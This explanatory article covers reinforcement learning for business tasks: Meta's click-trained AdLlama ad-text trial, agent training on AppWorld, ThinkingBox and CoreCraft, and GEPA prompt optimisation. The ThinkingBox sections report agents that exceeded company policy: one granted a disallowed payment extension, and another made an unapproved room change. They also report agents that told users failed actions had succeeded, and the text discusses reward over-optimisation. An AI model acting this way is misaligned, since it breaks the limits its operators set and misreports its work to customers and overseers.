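Before Text Generation existed, many advertisers tested several human-written texts for the same ad, using a feature called Multiple Text Options. Meta therefore had records of ads with the same image, title and target audience but different body text. Jiang and colleagues paired these texts and marked the one with the higher click-through rate as better. Click-through rate is clicks divided by impressions, the number of times the ad appeared on someone's screen. They kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters with at least 2,000 impressions each, which gave about 7 million pairs.

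They then fitted a reward model to the pairs with the same Bradley–Terry loss that InstructGPT used, but the preferences came from the behaviour of thousands of users instead of one labeller's opinion. The researchers call the whole method reinforcement learning with performance feedback (RLPF).

They also tried a simpler reward model that predicted the click-through rate of a single text, but it was worse at ranking similar texts. The probable reason is that the text explains only a small part of an ad's click-through rate. The rate $c_{ij}$ of text $j$ in ad $i$ can be written as

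$$c_{ij} = a_i + b_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

where $a_i$ covers everything the ad's texts have in common (the image, the audience, the industry), $b_{ij}$ is the contribution of the text, and $e_{ij}$ is chance. Suppose two texts for a bookshop get 3.0% and 3.2%, and two for an estate agent get 1.0% and 1.1%. A model that recognises the industry and predicts 3.1% for both bookshop texts and 1.05% for both of the others is never wrong by more than 0.1 percentage points, but it can't tell the bookshop which text to use. Subtracting one rate from the other within a pair removes $a_i$, so the text is the main thing left to learn from. PPO needs exactly this kind of comparison, between different rewrites of one ad.

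The pairs may still not fully isolate the effect of the text, because Meta's delivery system chooses who sees each ad. Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, argue that ad comparisons on such platforms mix the effect of the content with the effect of the targeting. Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, compared the users who saw each version in 181,890 A/B tests by Meta's advertisers. In 22% of the comparisons, the two audiences differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful gap. The imbalance disappeared when both versions had identical settings, but only 20 tests met that condition.

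Burtch and colleagues didn't study Multiple Text Options, which does keep the settings constant. If the problem occurs there too, the reward model has partly learned which texts Meta's system shows to people who click a lot. That may not matter to Meta, since the same system delivers the new texts, but it would be a bigger concern for a company that wanted to reuse such a reward model for its email campaigns.

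### What 57% accuracy is worth

The reward model picked the text with the higher click-through rate in about 57% of the pairs it had not trained on. Random guessing would get 50%, and InstructGPT's reward model got almost 70% when predicting the preferences of labellers whose data it had not trained on.

Some of the errors come from noise in the labels. Suppose the true click-through rates of two texts are 3.0% and 3.2%. With 2,000 impressions each, they get 60 and 64 clicks on average, but the worse text often gets more clicks by chance, so even a perfect reward model would agree with the recorded winner in only about 65% of such pairs. With 20,000 impressions each, it would agree in about 88%. The model therefore probably judges ads somewhat better than its 57% accuracy suggests, though that figure alone doesn't show how much better.

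A signal this weak can still be useful because each PPO update averages over many texts. If the reward model's error on one ad is unrelated to its error on the next, the errors mostly cancel, while any real pattern, such as clear calls to action attracting clicks, keeps pushing the weights in the same direction. Similarly, if 101 independent judges are each right 57% of the time, the majority is right about 92% of the time.

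The same averaging leads to over-optimisation, because an error that recurs in every ad, such as overrating exclamation marks, adds up just as a real pattern does. When the real signal is weak, even a small consistent error can outweigh it.

### Training and choosing a checkpoint

The researchers then used PPO to train the language model on about 5.5 million human-written ad texts. They used InstructGPT's objective, including its KL penalty, but subtracted a length penalty of $\alpha$ times the number of tokens because the model tended to write texts that were too long. With $\alpha = 0.005$, for example, an 80-token text has to score 0.2 more than a 40-token text to earn the same reward.

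PPO reliably raised the reward model's score, but after a certain number of steps the texts became repetitive or irrelevant, even though the objective included a KL penalty. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to over-optimisation and cite the experiment by Gao and colleagues.

They dealt with it by choosing the checkpoint carefully. During training they monitored the texts with an evaluation reward model, trained on a different part of the data and never used to supply the reward. They also had people compare a small number of texts.

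The evaluation model can catch errors that the training reward model picked up from its particular sample of ads. It is less likely to catch errors common to all the click data, such as scoring misleading headlines highly if they attracted more clicks. People can quickly spot misleading or irrelevant text, but they are poor at guessing which of two sensible texts will get more clicks. Human review and the evaluation model therefore complement each other fairly well, and a company with a similar reward model could cheaply use both.

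Neither of the two checks nor the reward measures whether an ad is true. The SFT model was trained partly on examples with invented claims, and a false discount could well attract clicks. Meta's product relies on advertisers to catch false claims, since they have to select each text before it runs. A company that sends generated text straight to customers would need some other check.

### The trial

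In a trial from 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 US advertisers to one of two models. AdLlama wrote suggestions for 17,217 advertisers, and the SFT model wrote them for the other 17,632. The researchers counted clicks and impressions in Facebook's mobile feed, but only for ads that advertisers created during the trial to prompt an immediate action, such as a purchase or sign-up.

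They estimated the effect with a regression that predicts each advertiser's click-through rate:

$$\log \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{clicks}_i}{\text{impressions}_i}\right] = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{AdLlama}_i + \beta_2 \log(\text{earlier rate}_i) + \dots$$

The variable $\text{AdLlama}_i$ is 1 for advertisers with the new model and 0 for the rest. The remaining terms cover industry, budget, account age and similar features. New advertisers had no reliable earlier click-through rate, so the regression uses a separate constant for them. The estimate of $\beta_1$ was 0.0651, and since $e^{0.0651} \approx 1.067$, AdLlama raised the click-through rate by 6.7% (p = 0.0296).

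| Outcome | SFT model | AdLlama | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click-through rate, adjusted | about 3.1% | about 3.3% | +6.7% |
| Click-through rate, unadjusted | 3.04% | 3.44% | +13% |
| Ad variations per advertiser | 16.8 | 19.9 | +18.5% |

In absolute terms, the adjusted effect is about two extra clicks per thousand impressions. The standard error of 0.0299 implies a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 13%, so AdLlama very probably beat the SFT model, but the gain could be trivial or large. Other forms of the regression gave almost the same estimate, one of them with a standard error about a quarter as large. Jiang and colleagues based their headline result on the larger, more conservative standard error.

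The 6.7% effect is an average over all the advertisers in the trial, including any who ignored the suggestions. Only about 26% of these advertisers had created an ad with AI-written text between the feature's launch and the start of the trial. If use stayed that low, the effect on the ads that actually contained AdLlama's text must have been much larger.

### Why the unadjusted gap is larger

Without adjustment, the click-through rate was 3.04% in the control group and 3.44% with AdLlama, a relative increase of 13%. That is about twice the adjusted figure. Such a large change may seem odd, because random assignment should make the two groups similar.

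A likely explanation is that a few very large advertisers dominate the unadjusted rates. Each rate is a group's total clicks divided by its total impressions, so an advertiser with a million impressions counts a thousand times as much as one with a thousand. The advertisers varied enormously in size, averaging about 16 million lifetime impressions before the trial, with a standard deviation about nine times as large.

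In a hypothetical test, the control and treatment groups each have one large advertiser (a million impressions) and 100 small ones (a thousand impressions each). All the small advertisers have a click-through rate of 3%. The new model has no effect, but by chance the large advertiser in the control group has a rate of 2% and the one in the treatment group has a rate of 3%.

| | Control | Treatment |
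|---|---|---|
| Average of the advertisers' rates | 2.99% | 3.00% |
| Total clicks divided by total impressions | 2.09% | 3.00% |

The first row looks perfectly balanced, but the second shows a gap of more than 40%. Jiang and colleagues checked the balance of their groups as in the first row, counting every advertiser equally, and found an average earlier click-through rate of 2.7% in both. This check can't detect an imbalance among the few advertisers who supply most of the impressions. The regression can correct for much of such an imbalance because it adjusts for each advertiser's earlier rate. That makes 6.7% the more trustworthy figure, even though the unadjusted difference has the smaller p-value (0.0046).

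### Better texts or more of them

Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more ad variations, while the number of ads they created barely changed. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions better. This is encouraging because AdLlama's reward was not based on what advertisers like.

It also complicates the main finding, because more variations give the delivery system more to choose from, which can raise the click-through rate even if the average text is no better. Suppose the appeal of texts follows a normal distribution and the delivery system always finds the best one. The best of three texts is then on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of four is 1.03 above it. This effect may explain some of the 6.7% gain. The distinction hardly matters for Meta, because its product includes both the model and the delivery system. But a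 company that sends one text to each customer would get only the part of the gain that comes from better writing.

### The missing baselines

The trial compared PPO with SFT and did not test a well-prompted model. AdLlama beat an SFT control that had learned partly from the output of a prompted model ten times its size. It is unknown whether AdLlama would have beaten that larger model if the larger model had been given a carefully written prompt and a few examples of successful ads. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, and a company choosing between PPO and prompting in late 2026 could prompt a far stronger model.

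The trial also does not separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of the data. AdLlama learned from the results of millions of ads, which the SFT model was not trained on. It would have been useful to include a third group using a model trained by SFT on the winning text from each pair. If that model had matched AdLlama, the gain would have come from the click data and PPO would have been unnecessary.

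Advertisers in both groups had an AI writing tool, so the trial can't show whether AI suggestions beat purely human writing either. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) trains an ad-writing model on click feedback and counts a text as successful only if it gets a higher click-through rate than the human-written text for the same product.

*Rewrite-to-Rank* includes the prompted baseline that Meta's trial lacked. It trains a model to rewrite ads so that systems that retrieve text for a language model include them more often and rank them higher. PPO did better than both prompt engineering and SFT in most cases. However, the tests used offline retrieval scores and no real users, so they offer only modest support for the idea that AdLlama would have beaten a good prompt.

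A company with click data can also use a reward model without training the model that writes the messages. In *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026), a prompted language model revises marketing messages over several rounds, guided by a Bradley–Terry reward model and written critiques of past results. The study then simulates a live test with 30 candidates. When the test gradually shifted traffic towards the messages that were doing well, the average result rose above that of the best human-written message as the budget grew. The average stayed near that baseline when the test split traffic evenly or included only the ten candidates ranked highest in advance. The ranking had apparently missed some of the best messages, as might be expected if such reward models are as weak as Meta's. The results are simulated and include no PPO-trained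 model for comparison, but the approach takes little enough effort to try before fine-tuning a model.

### Clicks stand in for purchases

Most of these advertisers want sales, sign-ups or donations. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that click-through rate is a proxy for the true goal, conversion rate, which is the number of purchases per impression. They used clicks because purchases are so rare that conversion rate is much noisier.

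Purchase counts are much noisier than click counts. At a click-through rate of 3%, a text with 2,000 impressions gets about 60 clicks. If 2% of clicks lead to a purchase, it gets about one purchase. Through chance alone, the number of clicks typically varies by about 13% and the number of purchases by almost 100%. To measure purchases as precisely as clicks, Meta would need 50 times as many impressions per text, and few of the 7 million pairs would have had that many.

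But a text can attract clicks from people who don't buy anything. In the same example, if the click-through rate rises by 6.7% while the share of clicks that lead to a purchase falls from 2% to 1.87%, sales are almost unchanged, and an advertiser that pays per click may be worse off. Jiang and colleagues describe the higher click-through rate as a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but they report neither purchases nor spending, so the trial doesn't establish that returns improved.

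Conversions can also rise more than clicks. In its *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Meta credited improvements in its ad-ranking and user-understanding models with an 8.3% increase in ad clicks on Facebook and a 15.7% increase in conversions. Those improvements affected which ads people saw, not how the ads were written, so they don't show AdLlama's effect on sales, but they do show that neither figure can be inferred from the other.

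One remedy is to include more of the target in the reward. *RELATE* (2026), another reinforcement-learning system for ad text, combines conversion rate with the quality and diversity of the texts in its reward. However, the conversion signal remains sparse, and somebody has to choose a weight for every added component.

### One round of old data

AdLlama was trained on a single batch of past results, all from human-written ads, so the reward model had no data on how users responded to AdLlama's own texts. Jiang and colleagues suggest training on the results of AI-written ads as well. That would give the reward model labels for the kind of text it has to score, and let the system adapt to new trends. They also propose weighting the reward by the chance that an advertiser will select a text, since a text that nobody selects gets no clicks.

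*Interactor* (2026), a system that writes descriptions for search ads, updates its click model daily with new logs. It also uses language-model judges that score each description against written quality criteria and explain their scores, so that the writing model can revise the text on its next turn. Daily updates should keep the reward model current, but they also create a feedback loop, because the writing model's descriptions affect the data later used to score its work.

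Meta doesn't appear to have published a second trial, so the 2024 trial remains the only public evidence of what PPO added. *Improving Meta Generative Ad Text using Reinforcement Learning* (Nikulkov, 2025), a conference talk in November 2025, presented the same system to software engineers. In January 2026, the section on ad creative in Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026) covered only video tools. *Meta launches advanced AI ad features* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that some advertisers gained access in June to a tool that generates new ads from what has worked for their business and then tests them. This is closer to the feedback loop that Jiang and colleagues proposed, but the announcement included no trial results. Meta says more than 9 million small businesses were using at least one of its AI tools for creating ads by July, but that figure measures only adoption.

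## Tool-using agents in business workflows: trained small models against prompted large ones

AdLlama wrote each ad in a single step, whereas a support or back-office agent looks up records, asks questions and changes databases over many steps. The resulting records can be used to compute a verifiable reward. Several teams have trained open models on simulated business tasks and compared them with leading models that were only prompted.

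### LOOP: PPO without a value model

*Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (2025), from a team at Apple, trained an agent on AppWorld. This benchmark simulates nine everyday apps, such as shopping, payment and music apps, with 457 functions between them. The agent receives a request and writes short pieces of code that call the apps, with no user to answer questions. A program then runs tests on the final state of the apps, which also check for changes that nobody requested. A task counts as complete only if every test passes, but the training reward is the share of tests passed.

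The team's algorithm, LOOP, is a variant of PPO that needs no value model. The agent makes $K$ attempts at a task, and LOOP compares the reward of each attempt with the average of the others:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

Suppose four attempts pass 100%, 50%, 50% and 0% of the tests. The best attempt gets an advantage of +0.67 because the other three average 33%. The two middle attempts get 0 and the worst gets −0.67. LOOP then uses these advantages in PPO's clipped term.

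GRPO does nearly the same but also divides by the group's standard deviation, which matters most when the attempts score almost equally. If three attempts pass every test and the fourth passes 90%, LOOP gives the fourth an advantage of −0.10, while GRPO gives it −1.73, the same as if it had failed every test.

PPO's clipping makes a difference only if a team uses each batch of rollouts for several updates. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which also trained AppWorld agents with LOOP, made one update per batch to save compute. The policy was still identical to the one that had produced the rollouts, so every probability ratio was 1 and clipping had no effect.

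The Apple team started from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and measured the share of ordinary test tasks completed:

| Agent | How the team adapted it | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | prompt only | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o | prompt only | 48.8% |
| OpenAI o1 | prompt only | 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | PPO with a value model | 50.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | GRPO | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | LOOP | 71.3% |

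The trained agent beat o1, a leading reasoning model at the time, by nine points, but the comparison did not include a search for better prompts for either large model. The gap between LOOP and the other two algorithms is also large, but it comes from one benchmark. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* compared PPO and GRPO more broadly and found no overall winner.

Training changed several of the agent's habits. It read the apps' documentation about 60% more often. It became roughly thirty times less likely to write that it was assuming something, and six times less likely to invent a value such as a dummy password. It gave up after a failed call about a third as often. It also largely stopped sending several pieces of code at once, which had kept it from reacting to the result of the first piece. These habits are good for any agent that handles records, but they are also easy to describe in a prompt,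 so some of the gain might have been available without training.

*Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) notes that even with partial credit, the Apple team left out the hardest tier of training tasks because it did harm. It also shows that AppWorld scores have risen since then, with a trained 14-billion-parameter model now reaching 86.9% and 67.6% on the benchmark's two test sets. A plain prompted agent using a frontier model scores in a similar range, and frontier models with extra machinery around the prompt score higher.

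### ThinkingBox: 507 workflows and a check on the records

Unlike AppWorld, Microsoft's ThinkingBox includes a customer to talk to and a company policy to follow. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) presents 507 test tasks set in five fictional organisations: an online shop, a hotel-booking company, a car insurer, the internal IT desk of an online bank, and the IT and HR desk of a consulting firm. The tasks are synthetic versions of real support cases from a private collection. Depending on the organisation, the agent gets 27 to 38 tools and a company policy that runs from 945 words at the shop to 3,684 at the hotel company. A typical task takes four to nine actions.

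GPT-5.4-mini simulates the customer. The customer's opening message is fixed and often omits something the agent needs, such as a booking reference, which the simulated customer supplies only when asked. The simulated customer is instructed to stay cooperative and keep to one goal, and it can send at most ten further messages.

When the conversation ends, a program scores the attempt $\rho$ at task $x$ with

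$$V(x,\rho) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} c_i$$

where each of the $m$ checks $c_i$ is 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. One failed check therefore makes the whole score 0. In every task the program compares the final database with the expected one. A missing change, a wrong value or an extra change means failure, but the agent may reach the right state by any route. In 30 of the tasks, a language model also answers a yes-or-no question about the agent's last message, for example whether it told the traveller that a quiet room is not guaranteed.

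A check on the conversation alone would miss many failures. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes an agent that confirms a traveller's quiet-room request but leaves the booking's field for it empty. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models to see how common such cases are. In 67% of them, the agent had changed something in the database, received no error from its last tool call, and ended with a normal closing message. A reward based on those three signs would have scored these failures as successes.

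In other failures, the agent takes the wrong action. In one insurance task, the agent looked up a customer's payment history and found two payment extensions in the past twelve months, the maximum that company policy allowed. It then granted a third and told the customer so. Every tool call had worked, and only a comparison with the expected records revealed the error.

### The hotel booking

Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them* follows one task before and after training. A traveller asks to move a $1,450 booking from a suite to a deluxe room, and company policy requires a manager's approval for the change. Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts. It updated the room, refunded money, marked the ticket as solved and told the traveller everything was done. A reward based on customer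 satisfaction would probably have encouraged this behaviour.

After GRPO training, the same model left the booking and payments alone in all 20 attempts. Nineteen attempts passed every check, and in the other the agent missed an expected tag.

This booking was a test task, so the model never trained on it. But suppose that on a similar training task, two of eight attempts handle the approval properly and leave the right records, while the other six change the booking immediately. GRPO then makes the two successes more likely and the six failures less likely, as in the earlier lamp example. The reward has no special term for approvals, but an unapproved change leaves the database in the wrong state, so training still makes it less likely.

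All-or-nothing scoring gives an attempt that forgets a tag the same 0 as one that refunds money without permission. Partial credit, as in LOOP, would distinguish them but can also reinforce serious errors. If an attempt makes an unauthorised refund and fails only two of a task's ten tests, it still earns 0.8. If the other attempts at the task do worse, the refund receives a positive advantage, and training makes it more likely. Partial credit therefore needs heavy weights on the errors a company most wants to avoid.

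### Training tasks and test tasks

The main training run used 187 tasks, none of which were among the 507 in the benchmark. Microsoft says the training tasks also came from different business domains, with their own policies, data structures and tool servers. However, they had the same general format, kind of simulated user and grading method as the benchmark tasks. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether training in some business domains helps in others when the tasks look alike, but it provides little evidence about agents in unrelated settings.

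To find useful tasks, the team first had GPT-5.4 attempt each candidate to confirm that it could be solved. The untrained Qwen model then tried each one several times. If it succeeded in $k$ of $n$ attempts, the team described its true success rate with the distribution

$$\text{Beta}\left(k + \tfrac{1}{2},\; n - k + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

which spreads probability over all the rates that could plausibly have produced that result. The team divided the range from 0 to 1 into five bands of difficulty and assigned each task to the band with the most probability. With three successes in eight attempts, 54% of the probability lies between success rates of 0.08 and 0.40, so the task counts as hard and stays in the pool. The team dropped tasks in the bands below 0.08 and above 0.90, because GRPO learns nothing when every attempt at a task has the same outcome. When such a group appeared during training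 anyway, the team replaced it.

Each of the 50 training steps used eight attempts at each of 18 tasks. That makes 7,200 simulated conversations, or nearly five rounds of eight for every task in the pool, not counting the replacements. The run updated all of the model's weights on 24 H100 GPUs, with no KL penalty. GPT-5 Chat played the customer during training, so the simulated user in the test was new to the trained model.

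Li and colleagues call step 50 the best checkpoint but don't say which tasks they used to choose it. If they chose it by its benchmark score, the reported result is slightly inflated. Luck in the choice can't explain much of the gain, though, because chance variation between attempts moves an average over 10,140 attempts by only about half a point.

### What training gained

The team ran every model 20 times on each of the 507 tasks. In the table, pass@1 is the share of all attempts that succeeded, and the last three columns show numbers of tasks.

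| Model | pass@1 | Passed all 20 | Passed some | Passed none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, trained | 60.78% | 107 | 339 | 61 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | 51.70% | 38 | 415 | 54 |

GRPO raised the average success rate by nine points and nearly tripled the number of tasks the model passed every time. The trained model's average is 2.5 points higher than that of GPT-6 Astra, which is far more expensive to run. The standard errors of the two scores are 1.7 and 2.0 points, so their order could easily reverse on another set of tasks. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 still score higher than the trained model.

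Gains differed by domain:

| Domain | Untrained | Trained | Gain in points | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop | 64.0% | 67.9% | 3.9 | 76.3% |
| Car insurance | 47.9% | 56.5% | 8.6 | 62.7% |
| Hotel booking | 53.4% | 62.7% | 9.3 | 68.1% |
| Bank IT support | 47.9% | 62.4% | 14.5 | 65.3% |
| Consulting IT and HR | 45.7% | 54.5% | 8.8 | 54.6% |

Training improved the model least in the shop domain, where the untrained model was already strongest. That gain is about the size of the standard error on either shop score, so much of it may be due to chance. After training, the model matched GPT-5.4 on the consulting tasks and came close to it in bank support, but it did not beat GPT-5.4 in any domain.

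### Why repeated success matters

An agent that solves a task 95% of the time has only a 36% chance ($0.95^{20}$) of solving it 20 times in a row.

| Success rate on one attempt | Chance of 20 successes in a row |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

A company that receives the same kind of request every day needs an agent near the bottom of this table, or a person to review the agent's work. Retrying rarely fixes a failure, because the failed attempt may already have refunded the wrong customer.

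Average success does not show this difference. GPT-6 Astra has a lower pass@1 than the trained Qwen model, but the number of tasks it passed on every attempt was more than twice as high. It was also more predictable, with the same result on every attempt for about three quarters of the tasks. A company could test it on each type of request, assign it the types it always handles correctly, and send the rest to people. The trained Qwen model's results varied between attempts on two thirds of the tasks, so a company could assign it much less work this way.

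The paper gives the untrained Qwen model a pass^20 of 10.93%, although 38 tasks out of 507 is only 7.50%. The two figures answer slightly different questions. The 7.50% counts tasks with a perfect record. For the 10.93%, Li and colleagues estimated a success rate for each task and raised it to the twentieth power:

$$\text{pass}^{20} = \frac{1}{507}\sum_{i=1}^{507}\left(\frac{C_i}{20}\right)^{20}$$

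Here $C_i$ is the number of successes on task $i$. A task with 20 successes adds 1 to the sum, a task with 19 adds 0.36, and a task with 18 adds 0.12. The sum must be about 55.4, which is 10.93% of 507. Tasks with 20 successes contribute 38 of that, and tasks that fell just short contribute the other 17.4.

This estimate tends to be too high, because raising to the twentieth power exaggerates lucky results more than unlucky ones. Li and colleagues use it because it can still distinguish between models that have few perfect records. The direct counts, which rose from 7.50% to 21.10%, are the right measure of the effect of training. Comparing 21.10% with 10.93% would understate the improvement.

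The trained model became more consistent, but the number of tasks it passed at least once fell from 453 to 446. Microsoft interprets this as sharpening, in which probability moves towards approaches that usually work and away from rarer ones. The drop could be chance, but there is no sign that training enabled the model to solve tasks it could not solve before. *DeepSeekMath* reports the same effect from GRPO on maths problems. This is a good trade for routine refunds, because a company gains little from an agent that finds the right answer once in 20 attempts.

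Better consistency also lowered costs. Microsoft divided the estimated price of running all 10,140 attempts by the number of tasks passed every time. Training cut this figure from $24.36 to $8.00, and the price per successful attempt from $0.177 to $0.139. For GPT-5.4, they were $6.80 and $0.131. On this benchmark, prompted GPT-5.4 was more accurate, more repeatable and cheaper to run than the trained Qwen model, even before adding the cost of training. The trained model would mainly suit a company that has to run its agent on its own hardware.

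### A smaller model and an older one

The team also trained two models with LoRA, which saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of additional ones. The overall score of Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion parameters, rose from 5.65% to 13.33%. More than half of this gain came from the online shop, where its score rose from 19.9% to 41.9%. Its score rose from 1.2% to 2.4% in bank support and from 2.3% to 3.4% in consulting.

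The likely reason is that the small model had too few successes to learn from. Before training, it failed all 20 attempts at 359 of the 507 benchmark tasks. The team trained it on tasks it could sometimes solve, but these were presumably the simpler ones, and what it learned from them didn't carry over to harder workflows. A company in this position would do better to start with a stronger model than to train for longer.

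Qwen3.6-27B, released in April 2026, improved most, from 32.94% to 53.17%. Its successor of the same size, Qwen3.8-27B, came out in August and scored 51.70% without the team's training. A company that trained the April model would have gained about as much as one that waited four months and switched. Training the newer model added another nine points, so the gains from training and from a new release can add up, but the company has to pay for training again for each new model.

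### Does the training transfer?

Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained an agent in a simulated computer-parts retailer with more than 2,500 linked records and 23 tools, and *EnterpriseBench CoreCraft* reports evidence from outside benchmarks. They all work for Surge AI, which sells training data and environments to AI developers, so the company has a commercial interest in the paper's conclusion that realistic environments like its own teach general skills.

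The trained model, GLM 4.6, is large, with 357 billion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for any one token. The team trained it with GRPO for one pass over 1,000 tasks, with 16 attempts at each. Experts wrote a list of criteria for every task, such as noticing that a power supply is too weak for a graphics card. A language model judged the agent's final response against the list, and the reward was the share of criteria met.

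Training raised the share of 150 held-out tasks on which the model met every criterion from 25.37% to 36.76%, level with prompted GPT-5.1 (36.86%) and ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 (33.49%). The gain is about 17 tasks, so its exact size is uncertain. The training and held-out tasks were random samples from the same simulated company, so the agent may have improved on the held-out tasks by learning that company's records and tools.

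The outside benchmarks rule this explanation out as the whole story:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL Simple | single function calls | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| BFCL Parallel | several function calls at once | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| τ²-Bench Retail | customer service at another shop | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon | long tasks across 32 applications | 18.8% | 25.6% |

The Toolathlon result is the most informative, because its tasks include managing servers and grading coursework, which have little to do with computer parts. The agent attempted each of the 108 tasks three times. After training, it passed 19 on every attempt, compared with 10 before. The share it passed at least once also rose, from 29.6% to 35.2%, but that doesn't necessarily mean the model learned to solve new kinds of task. If a model can already solve a task 20% of the time, and training raises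 that rate to 40%, its chance of at least one success in three attempts rises from 49% to 78%.

The trained agent also took more steps on these tasks, averaging 33.2 instead of 27.9. Mehta and colleagues think it was checking and refining its work more often, which would match the habits LOOP's agent picked up. Toolathlon scores an agent by running checks on what it did instead of using a judge, as CoreCraft does, so the agent is unlikely to have merely learned to write responses that the judge scored highly.

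Together, these results are fairly good evidence that training on one set of business tasks can improve an agent's work on others. It is unclear whether the environment's realism caused the improvement, because the team did not train the same model in a simpler environment, a comparison they list as future work. Ordinary practice at using tools might have worked just as well. They also trained only one model and reported the variation between runs for only one outside benchmark, Toolathlon.

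### The untested alternative: a better prompt

None of these experiments involved real customers. A real traveller who can't change rooms immediately might argue, change the request or book elsewhere, but ThinkingBox's simulated traveller stays patient. Customers also care about what the agent tells them, but 477 of the 507 tasks have no check on the agent's final message.

The comparison with large models also doesn't test prompts tuned to each model. Every model in ThinkingBox received the same general instructions, followed by the relevant company policy. This is a fair way to rank models, but a company that deploys GPT-5.4 can rewrite the instructions after seeing where it fails. The trained Qwen model had thousands of practice conversations in the same kind of environment, while the large models got the shared prompt, medium reasoning effort and a limit of 4,096 tokens per response.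 The experiment therefore shows that GRPO improved Qwen3.8-27B with its prompt unchanged, but it can't show that training beats prompting.

The failures suggest that better instructions could help. In about 80% of failed attempts, averaged across the models, the agent did not recover from a tool error, a refused action or an unsuccessful search. Some agents carried on as if the action had worked. In one case, the bank's software rejected an upgrade to an employee's access, but the agent told the employee that the upgrade had gone through. With an instruction to reread the record before reporting success, the agent might have caught the error.

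Changes to the surrounding software can prevent some errors without a better prompt or training. The hotel company could set its booking software to block room changes until a manager's approval is on file, which would have prevented all 15 of the untrained model's violations. Microsoft recommends human approval for changes that are hard to reverse, along with fewer tools and clearer error handling, but has not measured how much each would help.

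The 187 training tasks could also have been used to improve the prompt. Running the untrained Qwen model with the best resulting prompt on the 507 test tasks would have shown how much of the nine-point gain required changing the weights.

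## When a better prompt beats reinforcement learning: GEPA and its comparison with GRPO

Two earlier experiments compared PPO directly with hand-written prompts. In the 2022 InstructGPT study, giving GPT-3 a few worked examples in its prompt narrowed PPO's lead but did not eliminate it.

In *Improving the Language Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models Using Reinforcement Learning*, Somayajula, Hu and colleagues (2024) used tasks with definite answers, such as deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat model averaged 46.1 with instructions alone (zero-shot prompting), 58.7 with up to five worked examples (few-shot prompting), 78.5 after SFT, and 84.8 after PPO, which rewarded answers that matched the correct label.

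PPO's lead over SFT is less certain than its lead over prompting. On the sentiment task, the model scored slightly lower after SFT than with instructions alone (73.8 against 75.7), so something probably went wrong with that run. This task accounts for about two fifths of PPO's average lead over SFT.

Training also adds little over prompting when a model already does the task well from instructions. On a test of everyday cause and effect, PPO raised Llama 2 from 57.0 to 88.6 but Qwen2.5, a newer model of the same size, only from 96.6 to 97.0.

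Neither experiment included a thorough search for a good prompt. Prompt optimisation automates that search and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

### How GEPA searches for a prompt

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced a prompt optimiser whose name is short for Genetic-Pareto. A team supplies a simple starting prompt, training and validation tasks, a grader, and a limit on the number of rollouts. GEPA then repeats these steps:

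1. It picks a prompt from a pool, which at first contains only the starting prompt, and runs the agent with it on three training tasks.
2. The grader gives each attempt a score and a written comment, such as a list of documents the agent failed to find.
3. A language model reads the prompt, the record of each attempt, the scores and the comments. It then diagnoses what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. If the agent uses separate prompts for different steps, the model rewrites one of them at a time.
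4. The agent tries the same three tasks again with the new prompt. If the score improves, GEPA tests the prompt on all the validation tasks and adds it to the pool. Otherwise it discards the prompt.

When the rollouts run out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

The choice of prompt in step 1 matters a great deal. Suppose a pool for the refund agent contains three prompts, with these scores on four validation tasks:

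| Prompt | Broken lamp | Late parcel | Partial refund | Expired return | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.55 |

GEPA considers only prompts that are best on at least one task, and picks each in proportion to the number of tasks it leads. It therefore picks A three times as often as B and never picks C, even though C has a higher average than B. Prompt B presumably contains a rule about expired returns that A lacks, and picking B some of the time keeps that rule available for later prompts. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, GEPA gained 12 points over the starting prompts, while a version that always developed the prompt with the best average gained 6.

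### One prompt before and after

One of the test systems answers questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia article. It searches once, summarises the result, then writes a second search query. The starting prompt for that last step was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query."

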